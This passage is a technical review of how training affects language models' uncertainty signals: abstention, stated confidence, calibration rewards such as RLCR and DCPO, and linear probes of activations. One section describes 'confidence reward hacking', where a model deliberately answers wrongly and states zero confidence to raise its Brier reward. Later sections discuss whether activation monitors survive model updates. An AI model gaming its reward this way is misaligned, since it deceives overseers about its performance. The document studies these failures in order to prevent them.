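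Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average when s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 were compared with the instruction-tuned models they started from. Both were trained on written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the models often invented information missing from the questions. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy but left abstention flat on one mathematics set and lowered it on another.

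The Tülu 3 models give more direct evidence about RLVR, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Recall mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, except on questions with missing context, and then dropped after RLVR. One plausible reason is that the reward favors guessing over abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while an abstention scores 0.

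None of this measures an uncertainty threshold. A model may never say "I don't know" and still have high entropy on the questions it can't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable. Label-free training could make "I don't know" more or less common, because majority voting would reinforce that response if most samples contained it and suppress it otherwise.

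Newer methods train models to abstain, with mixed results. *REIN* (2026) reports 78.7% accuracy on answered questions at 90.5% coverage, averaged over two models and four benchmarks, so about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to assess their own solutions to answerable mathematics problems, and found that the resulting abstention carried over to unanswerable questions. The baseline in that paper was so overconfident that it accepted its best attempt almost every time.

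*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) had inconclusive results with reinforcement learning and points to one obstacle. Methods such as GRPO score each response against its group's average. If training subtracts 0.3 from the reward for answering and every sampled response is an answer, all the rewards and their average fall by 0.3, so the scores don't change. Training therefore doesn't push a model towards abstaining if it never abstains in its samples. The study's separate selector, which learned which answers to show, did raise coverage and lower the error rate on TriviaQA.

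A separate selector is also easier to adjust, because its threshold can be changed without retraining. Zhang and colleagues retrained one abstention method, TruthRL, with three different rewards for abstaining, and its coverage changed by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

### Checks an operator can run

The most useful labels are on answers that the system would accept. An operator can draw a random sample of these and check it against references or have an expert check it. If 59 sampled answers contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, since $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. Allowing for one error at the same confidence level raises the required sample size to 93. If the operator sampled from all answers instead, much of the labeling effort would go to ones the system already rejects.

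When many questions tie at the lowest uncertainty, they are worth auditing separately, because their error rate is the lowest achievable with that signal at low coverage.

Thresholds need refitting at every checkpoint, preferably for each subject separately. The labelled questions used to fit them must stay out of label-free training, even with their answers removed. Training on a question can make the model's sampled answers to it agree more, so a threshold fitted to those questions may not suit new ones. The reverse problem arises when a system trains on its users' questions as they arrive but not on the questions used to fit the threshold.

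For routine monitoring, Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, propose a signal that takes little enough computation to log for every short factual answer. It is one minus the normalized entropy of the answer's first meaningful token. On three released models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it averaged an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement among ten samples, and used about an eleventh of the computation for generation. The two signals had an average correlation of 0.67, so they would probably miss some of the same errors. Gabriel and Wang recommend calibrating thresholds for each domain, reporting errors and coverage at several settings, and adding outside verification where confident errors are dangerous.

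An operator can also track coverage at a fixed error rate across checkpoints. If accuracy holds steady but the share of questions the system can answer at a 5% error rate falls from 60% to 20%, the ranking of its most confident answers has deteriorated, even if average entropy hasn't changed.

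## Confidence that the model states in words

Verbalized confidence takes only one extra line of text and works through any chat interface. In principle, it could also stay accurate after entropy-minimizing training. Suppose a well-calibrated model is asked what year a bridge opened and answers 1932 in half of its samples. Training on its own majority answer might raise that share to 99%, but this adds no information about the bridge, so 1932 still has only a 50% chance of being right. If the model still stated 50% confidence, the user would get a warning that sampling could no longer provide.

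Whether a trained model does this depends mostly on whether its training rewarded accurate statements of confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't.

### The probability of an answer and the probability that it is right

A model normally writes its answer $a$ first and its confidence $q$ afterwards, so the probability of the pair splits in two:

$$P(a, q \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\,P(q \mid x, a)$$

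Sampling measures the first factor. The second factor is a separate distribution over confidence numbers, and the formula doesn't require the two to agree. A model can therefore give the same answer in every sample and state 60% confidence, or give ten different answers and state 95% after each.

The two numbers also measure different things, since $P(a \mid x)$ is how often the model writes an answer, while $q$ is supposed to be the chance that the answer is right. A model asked to name a French city might spread its probability over dozens of cities, so that each answer is unlikely but correct. If a question invites a common misconception, the model might give a wrong answer with high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues found that how often a base model gives an answer tends to match how often that answer is right, but they trace this to pretraining, and later training can undo it.

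The effect of label-free training on stated confidence should depend on which tokens the reward covers. A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the stated confidence. A token-entropy reward covers the whole response, including the stated confidence if the model writes one during training. A model that states 90% with probability 0.6 and 60% with probability 0.4 would then learn to state 90% every time, whether or not its answer was right. These are predictions from the formulas, since all the training experiments below used correct answers at some stage.

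*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers some direct evidence that stated confidence and output confidence are partly separate. In Gemma 3 27B, the activations just before the answer explained 0.27 more of the variance in stated confidence than the model's calibrated output confidence explained alone. They also explained 0.45 of the variance in output confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. The activations and the output confidence both predicted errors poorly, with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.62.

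### Both signals before and after reinforcement learning

Three groups trained models using GRPO and rewarded correct answers. Ma and colleagues, whose GRPO runs only slightly weakened the ranking by token probability, also prompted the same Qwen3-8B model to state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, and separately on mathematics. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming, with three random seeds each.

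| Study and test | Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Token probability | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Answer-token probability | – | 0.72 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Answer-token probability | – | 0.52 |
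| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.644 | 0.775 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | Stated confidence | 0.690 | 0.753 |

In Ma's experiment, stated confidence started out as the weaker signal and lost almost three times as much AUROC. The comparison is imperfect because asking the model for its confidence also changed its answers. Accuracy after GRPO was 57.4% when the model was asked for its confidence and 60.4% when it wasn't.

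Damani's model seems to have stated near-certainty almost every time. It got 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, the values a model with that accuracy would get if it always stated 100%. The probability of the answer tokens was about as overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues describe this token-probability baseline as poor, which is fair for calibration, but it ranked the HotpotQA answers fairly well and better than any other signal they tested. In mathematics it was almost useless, much like the final-answer tokens in the RENT experiments.

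Fan, by contrast, found that stated confidence got better at ranking answers after GRPO, although the scores varied a lot between seeds. Ma and Fan started from the same model, and their mathematics tests largely overlap, so the disagreement must come from the prompts, the training settings or chance. RLVR therefore doesn't reliably destroy or improve stated confidence.

### Reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model solved a problem, reasoned about its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model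 and dataset.

On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.084 and 0.675 for the ordinary GLM-4. The two models were almost equally accurate, so better answers don't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels, while a reasoning model built on the same family used a wider range of levels.

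Yoon and colleagues attribute better calibration to what they call slow thinking, which includes trying alternatives, checking, and going back. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and removing these steps made it worse. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained examples of such reasoning. The most direct evidence would be a comparison within Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights, but the printed results for its reasoning mode match those for QwQ, a different model, in every column. One row is probably a copying error, so this comparison is weak evidence until someone corrects the table.

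The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning improves stated confidence, because it compares finished models that differ in several ways, and at least one of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitation. Its findings are also compatible with Ma's, because Ma's group turned off Qwen3's long reasoning. Exploring alternatives before stating a confidence level may well help a model whose training has otherwise made it overconfident.

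### Why GRPO can push predictions to extremes

The studies in the table did not reward the model's stated confidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, rewarded it directly and found that GRPO still made the model overconfident. Their task was to predict events that are partly random, so the model's answer was itself a probability. A prediction of $q$ earned $\log q$ if the event happened and $\log(1-q)$ if it didn't. On average, this reward is highest when $q$ equals the true probability.

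The first experiment used a toy model that chose among 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. GRPO drove the predictions to 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and to 0.99 for every category with a rate above it. GRPO's ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.005 or less for two other algorithms, RLOO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the other two, because categories with different rates had the same prediction. All three algorithms had the same accuracy.

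The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's predictions cluster around 0.7. Raising a prediction slightly changes the reward at a rate of $1/0.7$ if the event happens and $-1/0.3$ if it doesn't. The average change is

$$0.7\times\frac{1}{0.7}-0.3\times\frac{1}{0.3}=0$$

so the predictions stay where they are. The spread of rewards within the group grows with the same two rates. Dividing by it cancels them, and a prediction one standard deviation above the group's average now scores about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The average becomes $0.7-0.3=0.4$, and training pushes the prediction up. The sum comes out the same at 0.8 and at 0.9, so the push continues to the top of the range.

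When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the ECE fell to 0.002. They saw the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. They evaluated the standard GRPO model well after its validation score had begun to fall, so its ECE reflects the result of a long training run.

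This is good evidence against one step in one algorithm, but it doesn't explain Ma's results, where the reward didn't depend on the stated confidence. The argument also relies on every prediction in a group having the same outcome, but when a model rates its own answers, some may be right and others wrong.

### Rewards for stating the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which nobody can expect to do better than by stating the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

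$$B = (q-a)^2$$

Lower is better, so training uses $-B$ as the reward. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it reaches its maximum of zero at $q=p$. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 yields −0.21 on average and stating 0.95 yields about −0.27.

With the Brier score alone as its reward, a model can raise that reward from −0.21 to 0 by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports that it occurs for some questions in practical datasets.

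Damani's method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), closes the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

$$r = a-(q-a)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r] = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best stated confidence is still $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being correct.

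Some similar rewards fail. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right gets $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, so a deliberate error is again the better choice. Tan and colleagues show that the same happens if the Brier term counts more than the point for correctness.

RLCR worked well in its first tests. In two thirds of the HotpotQA examples, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so that the model had reason to be unsure. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other datasets.

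| Model | Accuracy, % | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other data | ECE, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better than a second model, a classifier trained for the purpose. It also performed much better on unfamiliar questions, though it was still badly calibrated on them. In mathematics, however, the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

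Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing the analysis. Yoon's group also found that telling a model to reason about its confidence helped only a little.

Damani and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. A model that states 80% when it answers 1932 and 70% when it answers 1930 has a total of 1.5, so it must be overconfident in at least one. RLCR's totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions. An operator can run this check without labels, but it stops working as the samples come to agree, because the total for a single repeated answer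 can't exceed 1.

### Scoring a model on when to abstain

Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning reaches a similar reward by starting from the decision to abstain. In the scheme that Tan and colleagues take from earlier work by Kalai and others, a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold. Answering pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

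which simplifies to $p>t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A stated confidence $q$ settles this choice for every threshold at once, because the model answers whenever $t$ is below $q$. Adding up the scores over all thresholds gives a reward for the number itself. If each threshold has the weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

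$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. That is exactly RLCR's reward. Training a model to state its chance of being right and training it to abstain sensibly at many thresholds can therefore be the same thing.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a 4-billion-parameter model to state its confidence as a probability, and to abstain or flag individual claims when that confidence falls below a threshold the user sets. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard math problems, rejecting uncertain responses improved the model's ratio of accurate to hallucinated answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This improvement measures how well each model screens its answers, so a small model can score higher than a larger one while solving far fewer problems.

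### Does calibration conflict with accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward like RLCR's sets two goals against each other. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, $\phi$ the confidence attached to a response, $c$ the average confidence and $\ell$ the calibration loss. Their proposition multiplies the gradient that raises accuracy by the gradient that lowers the loss:

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

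The product is an inner product adjusted for how strongly each parameter affects the model's output. A negative value means that a step towards one goal moves the model away from the other. The result assumes that the model is overconfident, so lowering $c$ would lower the loss, and that right responses have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance is positive.

There is also a third assumption. The proof keeps the model's accuracy fixed when it differentiates the calibration loss, even though accuracy depends on the same weights. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 0.9, wrong ones 0.8, and half of the responses are right. Average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% by making right responses more common, average confidence rises to 0.86, but the gap shrinks to 0.26. If the loss is the squared gap between average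 confidence and accuracy $A$, and the derivative includes the change in accuracy, the product becomes

$$2(c-A)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr]$$

Because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so the value is never negative for an overconfident model. The proposition therefore doesn't show that accuracy and calibration must conflict. However, updates that lower average confidence by changing which responses the model writes do risk reducing accuracy, since less confident responses are more often wrong.

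Ma's remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), avoids that risk. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The answer tokens get the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens get a separate one:

$$r_{\text{conf}} = -\,\bigl|\,q-\bigl(\lambda \bar R+(1-\lambda)R\bigr)\bigr|$$

where $\bar R$ is the share of right responses in the group and $\lambda$ sets the mix. DCPO normalizes the two rewards separately and applies each only to its own tokens. The group's share is a steadier target than a single result of 0 or 1.

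This reward uses the absolute difference instead of the square, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. For example, if $\lambda=0.5$ and 70% of the responses to a question are right, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which are which does best by stating 0.85 every time rather than 0.7. Ma's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't apply to DCPO's reward. The bias may matter little in practice. A version that used only single results, where the bias towards 0 and 1 is strongest, still reached an ECE of 0.138.

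DCPO lowered the average ECE of stated confidence across five mathematics tests from 0.435, in the untrained model, to 0.128. GRPO alone lowered it to 0.372, mostly by raising accuracy, and RLCR lowered it to 0.139. DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was therefore accuracy, at 60.8% compared with 56.5%.

RLCR appears to lose less accuracy when compared with a fairer baseline. When the GRPO model also had to state its confidence, its accuracy was 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR's. RLCR was ahead on three of the five tests, and its deficit came from the two small AIME sets. RLCR also lost one to five points on the programming tests, and Fan and colleagues measured a loss of two to three points, so it does seem to reduce accuracy modestly. In Fan's mathematics runs, however, DCPO's ECE was 0.217, no better than GRPO's 0.199, although its AUROC was higher. Fan and colleagues were testing a rival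 method, but their result is still a reason to wait for an independent comparison.

### Targets taken from entropy

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a model to state the uncertainty that sampling would have found, which saves the cost of sampling in use. They drew several answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From the similarities between these lists they computed an entropy $S$, which is zero if all the answers are alike and grows as they spread out. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, then converted $S$ into a probability of error:

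$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(AS+B)}}$$

Fitting $A$ and $B$ required held-out questions whose answers were marked right or wrong. Finally, GRPO rewarded the model for stating an uncertainty close to $u$ for an answer it had already written.

On questions like those in training, the entropy targets reduced ECE from 41.99% to 7.2% and raised AUROC from 0.519 to 0.815. A Brier reward gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.834, but an ECE of 15.7%. On school arithmetic, which neither model had trained on, ECE was 3.15% with the entropy targets and 33.28% with the Brier reward, while the AUROCs were nearly equal. The entropy targets therefore did more to match stated confidence to accuracy than to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

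The comparison may have been unfair to the Brier reward. All the confidence statements in a group were about the same answer, so they shared one outcome, and Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's normalization causes overconfidence in that situation. Repeating the comparison without GRPO's division by the standard deviation would show whether it was unfair.

This method depends on the original model's answers still varying. If earlier training has reduced the entropy so much that $S$ is zero for many questions, the curve assigns the same $u$ to all of them. In the earlier example of 60 questions with zero entropy and 42 right answers, the best possible target is 30% uncertainty for every question, which doesn't distinguish the 18 errors from the right answers.

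Such uniform targets can teach a model to state the same confidence on almost every question, as happened in a failed experiment. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high. After fine-tuning, the model stated its maximum confidence on 98.4% of questions, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

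When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when the same targets were shuffled at random, so the model trained on the unshuffled targets had learned more than a format. That model stated only two confidence values, 5% and 95%, and the answers it rated at 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The result with the questions restored is exploratory, and the earlier failure came from a data filter, not entropy minimization. But whatever the cause, a model can't learn when to state low confidence from targets that are almost all high.

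Other targets do not depend on sampling. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a model to state scores computed from its own activations.

### A few favourite numbers

Even after training with a calibration reward, models tend to reuse a handful of values. Fan and colleagues measured this with the effective number of levels,

$$L=\frac{1}{\sum_v f_v^2}$$

where $f_v$ is the share of answers with stated value $v$. A model that states 95% half the time, 90% on 30% of answers and 100% on the rest has $L\approx2.6$. In Fan's tests, $L$ was below ten for the GRPO, RLCR and DCPO models. On programming problems, DCPO's highest value covered half of all the answers. The resulting ties limit an operator's choice of threshold, just as ties at zero semantic entropy do.

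Sampling the confidence number also adds noise. If a model outputs 0.9 on half of its attempts and 0.5 on the other half for the same answer, the average is 0.7. Each number differs from that average by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score.

An operator who can see the token probabilities can remove much of this noise without further training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probability $P(d)$ of each possible first digit after "0." and computes the expected confidence:

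$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

If the model puts probability 0.6 on the digit 9 and 0.4 on the digit 6, $c$ is 0.83. When Fan and colleagues tried a digit average on their GRPO model in mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864, but ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192. So the model's distribution over digits ranked answers well, and sampling a single number lost part of that ranking, but the averaged confidence was still too high.

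Their own method, CREDO, drops the written number. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads the confidence from their logits at a fixed position after the answer:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

This value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is always the same for the same text. It is also differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly with the weights, so training can reduce the squared error between $c$ and its target by ordinary gradient descent. With a sampled number, the algorithm has to try different values and compare their rewards. The target again combines the response's own result with the group's share of right answers.

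| Model | Mathematics: usable thresholds | Mathematics: errors at 50% coverage | Programming: usable thresholds | Programming: errors at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21 | 7.3% | 17 | 20.3% |
| RLCR | 15 | 4.8% | 12 | 19.1% |
| DCPO | 22 | 4.2% | 10 | 13.7% |
| CREDO | 372 | 1.4% | 932 | 11.5% |

The gain in mathematics is large, but in programming, the difference from DCPO at this coverage is within the margin of error, and RLCR made fewer errors when the system answered only a very small share of questions. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome its confidence failed to predict, which raised accuracy, so the readout doesn't account for the whole improvement.

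The readout is still a token distribution, so entropy minimization could sharpen it like any other. If later training rewarded low entropy at the position where the model outputs H or L, a confidence of 0.7 would drift towards 1 and one of 0.3 towards 0, whether or not the answers were right. Excluding that position from the reward would remove the direct pressure, but the readout could still shift because it shares its weights with the rest of the model.

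## Hidden activations, other models and earlier checkpoints as sources of uncertainty

The uncertainty signals discussed so far come from a model's output, meaning its token probabilities, its samples, or the confidence it states. Training can weaken these signals without erasing all the information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Some of that information may remain in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes before producing an output. An operator can also consult a different model, or a copy of the same model saved before the training.

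### Lost from the output or lost altogether

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use information theory to separate these cases. Let $Z$ be the correct answer to a question, $R$ the activations just before the output, $S$ the logits and $A$ the sampled answers. The network computes $S$ from $R$, and sampling depends only on $S$, so

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid A)$$

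Each term is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for an ideal reader. Their version uses the model's top answer instead of $A$. In the bridge example, strong sharpening removed information in the step from $S$ to $A$, so an operator who can see the probabilities still has that information.

When a classifier finds the correct answer in the activations of a model that gets it wrong, the output hasn't necessarily lost that information, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the first always has a logit of 0. The second has a logit of −1 when it is correct and −2 when it is not. The model picks the first answer every time, but the second logit always identifies the correct one.

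Activations sometimes add little to a careful reading of the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no detectable advantage for activations over logits on 193 errors by Pythia-1.4B, a small base model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that activations had an advantage of only about 0.01 over the output margin for two Qwen3 models. Neither study used a model trained to minimize entropy, which might lose more information about uncertainty between its activations and its output.

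### How a linear probe works

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on them while the language model stays fixed. To build one that detects errors, an operator would:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong.
2. Run the model on each question and response, and save the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, these form a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers.
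3. Put the numbers on a common scale and fit a weight for each one, so that the formula below predicts the marks as well as possible.
4. Repeat this for every layer, pick the best layer on a second set of questions, and measure AUROC on a third.

The formula is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

If a probe used only three activations, their values might be 2, −1 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 and an offset $b$ of −0.3, $w\cdot h+b$ would be 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance that the answer is right. *LUMOS* (2026) trains its probe in a similar way, but on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, so the probe scores answers the model may not have written.

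Some probes work before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted from the last token of the prompt whether a model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. For a forecasting model, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.76 before any reasoning. These probes give every answer to a question the same score, so they can predict that the question is hard but can't choose between two answers.

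Probes can also outperform confidence stated in words. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe trained only on TriviaQA was better calibrated than the stated confidence of two reasoning models, and it ranked answers better. The probe's ranking carried over to MATH-500, but an operator would have to recalibrate its probabilities for mathematics. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly found signs of corrupted input in a model's activations that the model's stated confidence did not reflect.

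### Predicting entropy or predicting correctness

Sharpening can affect two probes of the same activations very differently if they were trained to predict different things. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Once trained, the probe needs no sampling, which removes most of the computation that semantic entropy requires. Training it takes no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

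Those labels carry over any flaw in semantic entropy. In the earlier example of 60 questions with zero entropy, a semantic entropy probe would learn to label all 60 as low, including the 18 errors. Its continuous output might still give them slightly different scores, but its training would not push the errors towards higher scores. Refitting the probe after entropy minimization would make this worse, since even more of the errors would be labeled "low".

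A correctness probe learns from answers marked right or wrong, so it can separate questions that have the same entropy. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's TriviaQA answers had a semantic entropy of zero, but the correctness probe gave them a range of scores, often assigning the wrong ones a higher risk. Over all the questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. On Ministral 8B, however, the probe scored 0.750 and semantic entropy 0.823. The two signals were only moderately correlated, which is why combining them usually helped.

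Training a probe requires labelled answers, which label-free training was meant to avoid. A few hundred may be enough, far fewer than the thousands of problems typical of RLVR. But the labelled answers have to include the kinds of errors that matter, including confident ones.

### Whether a probe survives further training

A probe's weights fit one version of a model. If training moves the relevant activations, an old probe may fail even though a new one would work. Refitting the probe therefore tests whether the signal has moved or disappeared.

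Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the closest test with reinforcement learning, using public checkpoints of an OLMo-3 7B model trained with GRPO to write code. Each prompt listed pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one person's task. They tested whether a probe could recover the correct task from the model's activations.

| Probe | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
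|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, before training | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 |

Refitting the probe recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that training destroyed information, or only that a linear classifier could no longer decode it. The paper also describes the refitted probe inconsistently, in one place as showing no trend and in another as falling significantly. The probe was used to retrieve facts stated in the prompt, which is a different task from judging whether an answer is true.

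Other kinds of training give a mixed picture:

- Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained a probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones. On the instruction-tuned version, its accuracy was within four percentage points of a probe trained on that version. These were simple statements supplied by the researchers, such as which country a city is in, rather than the model's own errors.
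- Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for safety problems such as harmful requests and private data. LoRA fine-tuning lowered a fixed probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Retrained probes recovered most of the loss, and realigning the new activations without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it in a smaller test.
- Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes for harmful requests from base models to versions trained on another model's reasoning or tuned to follow instructions. On the main test, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

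Tsatsos also shows that a probe's threshold can become unreliable even when its AUROC stays stable. At the default threshold, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the models trained on reasoning. Tsatsos also tried reinforcement-learning checkpoints, but their activations had hardly changed from the base models', so the results don't show whether a probe still works after a large change.

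No published study appears to have tracked how well a probe detects a model's own errors during RLVR or label-free entropy minimization. Such a study would need new correctness labels after training, because the model's answers change. It would compare the old probe with a refitted one, both on all questions and on those where all the model's sampled answers agree. The probe may remain useful, because an entropy reward doesn't directly optimize its output as it does token entropy. But the probe reads activations that depend on the weights being trained, so training can still change its output indirectly.

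### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* measured how well probes detect errors that sampling misses. It called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 were all wrong and had the same meaning. For each of four models, the researchers built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors varied. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions.

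The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. The last four rows are for probes, which here were small neural networks instead of linear classifiers.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.886 | 0.749 |
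| Same, plus a second model | 0.922 | 0.828 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| Same, plus a second model | 0.937 | 0.864 |

The formula for ties explains semantic entropy's score. If every wrong answer belongs to a single-cluster question, then $b=1$ and the AUROC is $a/2$, which can't exceed 0.5. (Two of the eight individual results are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the detector drew separate samples.)

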